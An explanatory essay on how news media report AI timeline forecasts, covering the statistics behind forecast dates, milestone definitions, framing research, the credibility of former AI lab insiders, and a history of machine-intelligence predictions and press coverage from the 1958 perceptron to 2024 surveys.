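# News coverage of AI timeline forecasts and the credibility of former AI lab insiders

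## What a timeline forecast states and what a news frame does to it

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to reach a defined milestone by given dates. Survey researchers collect forecasts from AI scientists, prediction markets derive them from bets, small research groups build models to compute them, and the heads of AI companies offer them in interviews. The milestones range from software that can replace a company's programmers to machines that outdo people at every task. Most people see the forecasts in the news, where a headline has room for one year and perhaps a description of the forecaster, such as "former OpenAI researcher". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is one of a handful of companies, along with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems.

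A complete forecast includes a milestone defined precisely enough that people could later agree whether it had happened, a probability distribution that divides 100% among the possible dates and "never", and any conditions, such as the assumption that nobody deliberately slows the work down. A headline usually includes only a single year.

### Mode and median

Suppose a forecaster, writing at the end of 2026, holds these (invented) beliefs about some milestone:

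| Period | Chance that it happens then | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 17% | 37% |
| 2029 | 12% | 49% |
| 2030 | 9% | 58% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 17% | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% | |

Her most likely single year, the mode, is 2027. Her median, the date by which she gives the milestone an even chance of having happened, falls early in 2030, when the running total passes 50%. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that it does not happen in 2027. She can state any of these without contradicting the others. Mode and median come apart because the distribution is lopsided: the milestone cannot arrive before 2027, but it could arrive decades later or not at all, and those distant possibilities push the median back without making any one distant year likely. (She has no average date to give, since part of the last 25% stands for "never".)

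If a forecaster gives 2027 in the spring and 2030 in the autumn, a newspaper may report a three-year delay even though the two years are different kinds of figure and her forecast has not changed. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, lists stories in four newspapers that made this mistake. They compared the group's old modal (single most likely) year with a newer figure of a different kind. The group concedes that it had not displayed the comparable figures very prominently.

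A reporter who follows only the most likely year can also miss a real change of mind. If our forecaster moves ten points from 2028 to the bottom row, she has lost a good deal of confidence and her median moves into 2031, but her mode is still 2027.

A forecaster's date can also move later without any discouraging news. If 2027 passes without the milestone, she has to redistribute that year's 20 percentage points among the remaining rows in proportion to their existing probabilities. With nothing else changed, 2028 becomes the most likely year, at about 21%, and the median moves to 2031. Her dates can move later every year in this way while her reasoning stays consistent. The miss is only weak evidence against her forecast, because she gave the milestone just a 20% chance of arriving in 2027.

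When a forecast comes from a computer model, the result of a single run with every uncertain input set to its median is also easy to mistake for the median forecast. The AI Futures Project distinguishes this result from the median of many simulations, and the two can differ noticeably. Suppose a milestone needs both more chips and a new training method, and each independently has an even chance of being ready by 2030. The single run gives 2030, but the chance that both are ready by then is one in four, so the median of the simulations is later.

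Surveys of experts have the same problem, and the choice of statistic can even determine whether a forecast appears to have moved earlier or later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a 2023 survey, gives 2047 as the year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, 14 years earlier than the 2016 figure of 2061. But the year for a 10% chance moved later, from 2025 to 2027. The wording of the question also matters. Researchers asked to give probabilities for fixed years produced later dates than those asked to give years for fixed probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, puts the effect of such differences at 10 to 15 years.

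### Conditions

In November 2026 members of the AI Futures Project forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). In the same post they urged AI companies to pause or slow down, so they hoped this assumption would turn out to be wrong. Two days later the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 published *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), which mentions the condition in the body but not in the headline. The headline translates roughly as "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune: super AI researcher may come next year".

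Suppose the 20% for 2027 in the invented table assumes that nobody slows AI development, and the forecaster also believes there is a 30% chance of a slowdown strict enough to rule out 2027. Her unconditional figure is then 0.7 × 20%, or 14%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that collective action to limit or pause AI progress makes timelines longer.

Conditions also make a forecast harder to prove wrong, however. A forecaster whose date passes can always blame a slowdown, unless she said beforehand what would count as one. Few people would object to the condition in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which describes a panel of 49 researchers who had to assume only that science would continue without major negative disruption. "No substantial deliberate slowdown" is a stronger assumption when governments and companies are openly discussing one.

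*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) narrates one possible course of events in detail, from clumsy AI assistants to superhuman AI. The writers' modal year was 2027, and their medians were somewhat later. Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true as told. If a scenario has twenty steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that they all happen is about 12%. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, accepted this trade-off in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is valuable to work out specific hypotheses even when any particular one is improbable. That seems a reasonable defence, but a reporter who presents the plot as the prediction overstates what the writers believe.

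### Which milestone

The date also depends on what is supposed to happen. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly drops the familiar term AGI (artificial general intelligence) in favour of narrower ones. With the plainer wording of the group's later posts, including AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the main ones are:

- Automated Coder (AC): an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
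- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a working test, such a system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.
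- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In January 2026, Lifland's median for AC was in 2032 and his median for TED-AI was the start of 2035. The gap between these medians was much smaller than his uncertainty about AC alone, which he gave a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085. By November, Lifland and his colleagues all thought SAR likely in 2027, but the probabilities they gave for TED-AI arriving before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. The time between milestones is also disputed. Mowshowitz expects TED-AI to follow quickly once AI can do the research needed to build better AI, while anyone who doubts this has reason to expect a longer gap.

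The choice of milestone has moved academic researchers' median forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey, the median was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the point at which every occupation could be fully automated. This gap is odd because an occupation consists of tasks. The most likely explanation is that many respondents had not worked through what the two definitions imply. The AI Futures Project also doubts that most experts have thought much about such forecasts.

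"AGI" is looser than any of these. It generally means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but forecasters disagree about which people, which tasks and how to check. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. Google DeepMind's scale, for example, rates frontier language models as "Emerging AGI", its first level, and reserves the usual sense of AGI for a higher level. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that the term's meaning has drifted since it spread beyond technical papers. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. A reader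 who sees "AGI by 2030" one week and "AGI is here" the next may be seeing two definitions of AGI rather than a disagreement about the facts.

Human extinction is a separate event from the automation of coding. Mowshowitz lists several things that people may be counting down to, including an AI with particular abilities, the automation of AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover by AI, and the death of everyone. The AI Futures Project objected to a Guardian headline that read "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The revised timeline came from a model of AI capabilities. The Independent told readers that the new study concerned automated coding and superintelligence, but then described the scenario's ending, in which AI wipes people out around 2030. Getting from a date for automated coding to a date for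 extinction requires assuming that the coding systems lead to superintelligence, that people lose control of it, and that it then has both the means and some reason to kill them. Each assumption has its own probability, so a forecaster may expect automated coding soon and still think extinction is unlikely.

### Frames and agendas

A newspaper that confuses a forecast's mode with its median has made an error it can correct. But much of the difference between a forecast and a story about it comes from selection and emphasis, which can shape a story even when every detail is accurate. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave communication researchers a standard definition. To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) in a text, in a way that promotes a view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally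 and what remedy to apply. A single story need not do all four. Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy.

Journalists could print the table from the invented forecast accurately and still frame it in several ways. One might present it as a warning about machines slipping out of human control, blame companies for racing, call them reckless and recommend a pause. Another might write about a contest with China, in which hesitation causes the danger and building faster is the remedy. A third might treat the forecaster as the problem, saying that she keeps changing her dates and enjoys the attention, and that the public should stop listening to her.

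What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the option with a certain outcome was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% when the same option was described as 400 people dying. "A 20% chance next year" and "an 80% chance that it won't happen next year" are also equivalent, but it would take a separate experiment to find out whether readers of AI news respond to them so differently. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

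Framing need not involve deceit. *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) describes it as a tool journalists need to fit a complicated issue into the available space. The paper distinguishes framing, which concerns how people think about an issue, from agenda-setting, the tendency of audiences to attach importance to the issues that news organisations emphasise. A month of mocking stories about AI forecasts could therefore lead the public to see AI as a more important issue while persuading few readers that the forecasts are right.

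The classic evidence for agenda-setting comes from the 1968 American presidential campaign. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, and compared the issues they named with coverage in the newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that served the town. Emphasis in major news items and the voters' ranking of issues correlated at 0.967. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlation does not prove the effect, since journalists and voters may both have been responding to the same events or public worries. Agenda-setting is also harder to separate from framing in practice than in the definitions. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar argue that researchers have stretched "framing" until it overlaps with agenda-setting and with persuasion in general, and explains very little.

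### The person behind the forecast

Few readers can check a forecast of this kind, so many will judge the forecaster instead. Source credibility is how believable an audience finds a speaker. Psychologists at Yale in the 1950s divided it into expertness and trustworthiness, according to *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*. *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* describes expertise as the ability to know the truth about a topic and trustworthiness as the motivation to tell it. Some later models, such as the one in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, split trustworthiness into integrity and benevolence. All of these are perceptions, so an audience can find a speaker highly credible even when the speaker is wrong.

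A former insider is someone who worked at a frontier AI company, has left, and speaks publicly about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, is a prominent example. OpenAI hired him the year after he published an earlier scenario, and *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the job limited how far he could speculate in public. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. Current insiders (employees, executives and board members) have fresher knowledge of what their companies are building, but they still answer to an employer. The label "former OpenAI researcher" may suggest both expertise and independence, and it is short enough to fit easily in a headline. The November 2026 update had six authors, with Lifland listed first, but 凤凰网 put Kokotajlo's old job in the headline.

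## Press treatment of machine-intelligence predictions from 1958 to 2024

### The perceptron, 1958

In July 1958 the US Navy invited reporters to watch a computer learn. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had designed the program, which he named the perceptron, as a simplified model of a network of brain cells. It ran on an IBM 704, a five-ton computer that read punched cards. After 50 attempts the program could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times printed a wire-service report that the Navy expected its "embryo of a computer" to "walk, talk, see, write" and more, as quoted by the marketing blog Visionary Marketing (2024). The Navy expected to have its first thinking machine in about a year, at a cost of about $100,000.

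Rosenblatt (1962) later blamed the newspapers in the preface to his textbook, *Principles of Neurodynamics*, comparing them to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and singling out a headline from Tulsa, Oklahoma: "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". But he had encouraged such coverage himself. In the summer of 1958, he announced in his laboratory's magazine that "we are now about to witness the birth" of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings without human training (Rosenblatt, 1958). Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* also quotes his claim that brains could be built that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their own existence.

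In the preface, Rosenblatt gives two other reasons for his colleagues' hostility. His first reports lacked mathematical rigour, and people mistook a model of the brain for an attempt to build artificial intelligence. He thought this confusion was perhaps the most important reason, though his 1958 article made the mistake understandable.

The Navy did get a machine, the Mark I, which had 400 light sensors. Film from the mid-1960s shows a researcher training it to distinguish photographs of men and women, and it misclassified George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman. In Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, the Cornell computer scientist Kilian Weinberger explains that the room-sized machine imitated a single neuron. Networks of artificial neurons went out of fashion, came back in the late 1980s to read handwritten ZIP codes, and flourished once graphics chips and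 the internet supplied enough computing power and data. Today's AI systems descend from them, so Rosenblatt had picked the right approach, although the Navy's timetable was far too optimistic.

### Herbert Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, published his predictions himself, so we don't have to rely on a reporter's account of them. In a 1957 lecture written with his colleague Allen Newell, he told an audience of operations researchers that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and another would write music that critics took seriously. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) remarks on how much change these very well-informed men expected in a decade.

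IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction. The following year a philosopher emailed Simon to ask where he had published it, and their exchange is available as Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*. Simon replied that he considered the 1957 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons, adding that "some people never seem to learn".

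Herbert Simon's most famous forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation*, but Luke Muehlhauser, who studied old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced it to 1960. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser points out that Simon went on to explain why people would still have jobs. Simon relied on the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which work is divided according to who is relatively better at what, even if one party could do everything. He expected people to keep jobs involving rough physical surroundings, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem-solving.

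Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI. The context does show that Simon was not predicting a world without work. But he introduced the sentence with the word "technologically", and as a claim about what machines would be able to do, it is as sweeping as it sounds. The prediction had not come true by 1980, or by 1985, the deadline when counting from the book's publication.

At least one prominent reviewer, the economist Robert Heilbroner, disputed a different part of the book, Simon's income forecast. Simon expected the average American family to earn $28,000 (in 1966 dollars) after the turn of the century. Heilbroner calculated that the same growth rate would bring that income to $224,000 a century later, and doubted that people would want enough goods to spend it all, according to Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013).

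More cautious forecasts from the same years are seldom quoted. In 1960, J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, described a period in which people and computers would work together before machines could do much thinking alone. An Air Force study group had estimated that this period would end around 1980, leaving 15 years of such collaboration, but Licklider wrote that the 15 years might be 10 or 500.

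### *Life* meets Shakey, 1970

In 1970, Brad Darrach of *Life* magazine wrote about Shakey, a wheeled robot built by researchers at Stanford, in an article titled "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person". He quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT, another founder of the field, as saying "with quiet certitude" that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, then educate itself to genius level in a few months. Darrach wrote that he had checked this with other researchers, that many found the timetable a little wishful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common reply.

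Minsky denied having said it. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gathered a good deal of evidence against Darrach's reliability. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, recalled that the laboratory was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything, yet Darrach described the robot, Shakey, hurrying from office to office. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout and gave Alan Turing the first name Ronald. He also told readers that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from earth, while the historian Daniel Crevier wrote that it could barely get down a straight corridor.

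Still, the optimism that *Life* exaggerated was real. Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that range is from 1981. Nobody can establish what he told Darrach. People who repeat "three to eight years" as Minsky's forecast should at least mention that he disowned it.

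A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence is better evidence of what the field believed. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, about 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. If people often said "give us 15 years" in 1970, they were a minority of the field or the people Darrach chose to ask.

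### Lighthill and the Fifth Generation

Pessimistic forecasts could also have consequences. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a scathing review of AI research in Britain, which the government relied on when it ended support for the field at all but two universities. The BBC televised a debate between Lighthill and three researchers. DARPA, the American military research agency, also cut its AI spending around this time. Historians call the period the first "AI winter" but disagree about its dates, and one of them, Nils Nilsson, dates the start of a boom to 1975.

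In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Other countries seemed to treat it as a contest between nations. The United States formed a research consortium to protect its competitiveness, and Britain restored the funding it had withdrawn after Lighthill's report. The Japanese project ended in 1992 without producing the promised machines.

Meanwhile, companies were making money from expert systems, programs that apply human specialists' rules of thumb to one narrow job. The best-known checked computer orders for the manufacturer DEC and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. *Fortune*'s articles on the boom were more careful than their openings suggest. A 1982 article opened with a comparison of "genuine intelligence" in a computer to the Industrial Revolution and the question of whether researchers were on the threshold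 of a breakthrough. The rest covered how hard it was to get even simple programs to work, and the last section was about exaggeration. In 1984 the same writer called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, then told readers that the systems had no special claim to intelligence.

Researchers were also worried, and at a panel discussion in 1984, near the height of the boom, they introduced the phrase "AI winter" to warn of what would follow if expectations stayed so high. Investors lost patience later in the decade because expert systems disappointed them as a commercial product. Muehlhauser found only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and all three were based on extrapolating the growth of computer power, which had little to do with expert systems. People who cite the 1980s as a second time that experts wrongly promised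 human-level machines are mostly counting promises about expert systems.

### Kurzweil, Bostrom and Hawking

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the press two dates it could cite for years. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence would vastly exceed that of all humanity, would come in 2045. *Time* used the second date on its 2011 cover, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", which presented a hoped-for consequence of the singularity as the forecast itself. Kurzweil repeated both dates in a 2024 sequel.

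By 2014 news stories about AI focused on its dangers. That year *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that people might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than themselves. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October the Guardian ran the headline "Elon Musk: artificial intelligence is our biggest existential threat". In December Stephen Hawking was talking to the BBC about his new communication software when he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Neither he nor Musk had worked as an AI researcher or attached a date or probability to these warnings.

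The dates Bostrom could offer came from other people. For the book, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller had polled several groups of researchers, including the 100 most cited in AI. In their letter of invitation, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reprints, they warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". Of the top 100, 29 replied. Across all the groups, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving between 2040 and 2050, a forecast much less alarming than Hawking's sentence and much harder to put in a headline.

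### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Famous stories are an unrepresentative sample of coverage because people remember them for being extreme. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) tried to measure typical coverage. They collected every article the New York Times had published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016, more than three million, and picked out the roughly 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated it from pessimistic to optimistic about the future of AI, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it mentioned.

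Articles about AI became scarcer after 1987, reached their lowest level in 1995 and multiplied from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, including after 2009, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

The specific concerns in the coverage changed much more than its overall tone. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. Worry about jobs rose sharply, hope that AI would make work easier became less common, and hope for its use in medicine grew. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, when the paper reported that the industry was cutting back after failing to keep its promises. Many later articles that made this complaint described earlier disappointments, so the history of failed forecasts had become a standard part of the coverage.

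Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if at least one of the three workers had ticked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, it included every relevant paragraph that any worker had flagged, but about a fifth of the paragraphs it counted were mistakes. Requiring two workers to agree removed the mistakes but missed 41% of the genuine cases. They did not run the same check on loss of control, which came up only 231 times in thirty years, so the size of the increase in that concern is uncertain. There is better evidence that it rose, because they found a similar rise in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015.

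On the scale from pessimism to optimism, an article could count as pessimistic because AI had stalled or because it was advancing dangerously fast. The study therefore also cannot show whether the Times led its readers to expect powerful AI sooner. It does provide evidence, from one newspaper up to 2016, against the idea that the press had always treated AI mainly as a menace.

### The letters and the survey of 2023

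In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The New York Times headline began "Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I." In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) notes that he left to speak more freely. The Times covered the statement under the headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn".

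Neither the March 2023 open letter demanding a six-month pause nor the May 2023 statement on extinction risk contained a timeline forecast. The demand for a pause implied that something might happen soon, but the signatories did not have to agree about what or when. No leading laboratory announced the pause. The May statement was so brief that people with very different expectations could sign it. Reporters could cite famous signatories and the word "extinction", but readers did not learn how likely those people thought extinction was. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the risks of language models, objected to the March letter's framing. They replied that talk of hypothetical future minds drew attention away from the harm companies were already doing.

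Fors Connolly and colleagues surveyed 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024, about a year after this coverage began. Only 28.4% believed that AI would ever lead to machines that could do every type of job as well as people, and most of them expected this to take more than 20 years. Yet 33.9% believed that AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. These results are hard to reconcile, since a superintelligent machine could presumably do people's jobs. Perhaps respondents knew of uncontrollable superintelligence from films and headlines and had rarely encountered the idea of machines doing every job, but the survey did not ask where their beliefs came from.

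Experts' answers can be just as hard to reconcile. In the autumn of 2023 the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. This was the survey with the 69-year gap between tasks (2047) and occupations (2116). An editor who wanted one date from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* had more than those two to choose from:

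| What researchers were estimating in 2023 | Resulting year |
|---|---|
| 10% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2027 |
| 50% chance of the same, from those asked to name a year | about 2040 |
| 50% chance of the same, both question formats combined | 2047 |
| 50% chance of the same, from those asked for the chance by a given year | about 2057 |
| 10% chance that every occupation can be fully automated | 2037 |
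| 50% chance that every occupation can be fully automated | 2116 |

The same paper offered some support for two possible headlines, "AI could outperform humans at everything by 2027" and "Experts see no full automation this century", though either would have misled most readers.

The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations produced such different dates, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automating all of them seem harder. Some people may also have answered when employers would actually replace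 workers, although the question asked only when machines would be able to do the work.

Reporters could also choose how to describe the change since the 2022 survey. The expected date for machines to outperform people at every task had moved 13 years closer, a much larger change than in the forecasts for specific tasks. For the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, such as writing a hit song or folding laundry, the average date moved by one year, and 11 of the dates moved later. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the two open letters all came out between the surveys, so it is unclear how much researchers were responding to the technology and how much to the public argument about it.

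*New Scientist* used a different number in its January 2024 headline, "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". Five per cent was the median answer to a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The mean was 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. All these numbers reflect what researchers believed in late 2023. About 15% of those invited took part, and their expertise was in AI, not forecasting.

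### "Always twenty years away"

According to an old joke, human-level AI is twenty years away and always will be. The usual evidence for this is *How We're Predicting AI*, in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) assembled 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They found that dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common, that experts contradicted one another considerably, and that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

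Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison of experts with non-experts was the result of a spreadsheet error, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. Their public data did not separate experts from non-experts, and they had compared odd mixtures instead. According to AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, one of these combined experts who gave no reasons with non-experts who listened to experts. When AI Impacts plotted AI researchers, futurists and others separately, the groups looked fairly different.

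The finding about 15 to 25 years still holds, but it supports a weaker claim than the joke makes, because the most common answer need not be the one most people give. The 95 predictions are also less independent than their number suggests. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from the collection and found that 46 came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who expected AI soon had more reason to publish a date than people who thought the question premature, so a collection of published dates probably leans early.

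The joke that AI is always 20 years away fits some forecasters well. In 1959 the British mathematician I.J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. By 1970 he was predicting an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, plus or minus ten years. His central estimates were thus 20, 16 and 24 years away when he made them. The joke does not fit Kurzweil, whose predicted date of 2029 was 30 years away when he published it and five years away when he repeated it in 2024.

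Surveys don't support the joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. In 1972, nearly three-quarters of the experts surveyed expected it later than the early 1990s. If the joke were true, the predicted date would also get a year later every year. The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 instead gave 2061, 2060 and 2047, so the distance shrank from 45 years to 38 and then to 24. The last figure is close to 20 years, but researchers reached it by shortening much longer estimates.

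### Whether past failures count against present forecasts

Many people conclude from this history that experts are probably wrong about thinking machines now because they were wrong before. The argument has some merit, since anyone still using a forecasting method that has repeatedly failed deserves less trust. AI Impacts notes that older and newer predictions have similar distributions, apart from the very oldest, which is weak evidence that forecasters were not paying much attention to what had happened in between. Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous AI predictions in detail, including Kurzweil's, and judged experts' timelines generally unreliable in an academic paper summarised in MIRI's *New Paper* (2014).

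But a run of failed forecasts is weaker evidence against new ones than it may seem. Until a milestone is reached, every forecast whose date has passed must have failed, whether the milestone is one year away or a hundred. The failures show that the early optimists underestimated the problem, but not by how much, and they are little evidence against a forecaster who reasons differently. The failures were also not independent. Several early researchers believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have understood the core of human thought. If five people predict AI because of that idea and it turns out to be wrong, they have made something closer to one mistake than to five.

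Pessimists have made mistakes too. After Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple neural networks had severe limits, funding for research on them dwindled to almost nothing. Their mathematics was correct, but people who concluded that neural networks had no future were wrong, and the approach became the most productive line of work in the field.

The sceptics of the time who judged well had specific reasons for their doubts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods of AI researchers in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Muehlhauser expected to find the report worthless but concluded that Dreyfus was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might take a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job.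 That is a fair description of a modern neural network. Both men based their doubts on what the machines did and how they did it, at a time when there was hardly any record of failed predictions.

The main reply to the argument from past failure is that forecasters now have measurements. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, concedes that forecasts long rested on intuition. A 2020 attempt to improve on intuition compared the computing power used to train AI with that of the human brain. It gave a median of about 2052, but the answer moved by decades depending on the biological comparison chosen. Schubert puts more weight on METR, which tests AI systems and tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. He cited a doubling time of three months for task length, and METR's estimate in November 2026 was about 3.6 months.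 He also cites customers' spending on AI, arguing that people who use a product every day are unlikely to be badly wrong about its value.

Simon had nothing like this in 1957, but the few forecasters of the 1970s and 1980s also extrapolated from a trend, the growth of computer power. Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Schubert, objects that you can't predict the future from a trend unless you can explain what causes it and why the cause will last. Revenue could grow quickly because narrow tools are useful, and then level off. Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth fell to about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, from about 144% the quarter before, according to a securities filing reported by *Fortune*. Some METR researchers also acknowledge that its tasks are tidier than most jobs.

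This argument is better than the one about Simon and Minsky because evidence could settle it. If systems that complete long, well-defined tasks fail at ordinary messy work, today's forecasters will have repeated the mistake that *Fortune* in 1982 called the "first-step fallacy", the belief that success with a simple system is the first step towards an intelligent one. If the systems can do the messy work too, it will not matter much that people in 1960 expected such systems by 1980.

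## What studies of AI news coverage have found

Many computer scientists and technology workers complain that AI coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots, while critics of the industry complain that reporters print whatever companies tell them. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, discusses both complaints in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* and mostly agrees with the industry's critics. Fast and Horvitz counted more optimistic than pessimistic articles about AI in the New York Times, which also lends some support to the critics' view, but their count ended in 2016. Other researchers have since examined tens of thousands of articles, and their results conflict.

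### Whom reporters quote

Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors reviewed 30 published studies of AI news. Nielsen reports that most found a strong increase in coverage and "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Industry's prominence in the coverage may explain these findings. In British research that Nielsen's institute carried out in 2018, nearly 60% of articles about AI dealt with an industry product, initiative or announcement, and 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. Researchers in Canada also found very few critical voices. Most of this work predates the boom in generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text or images on request.

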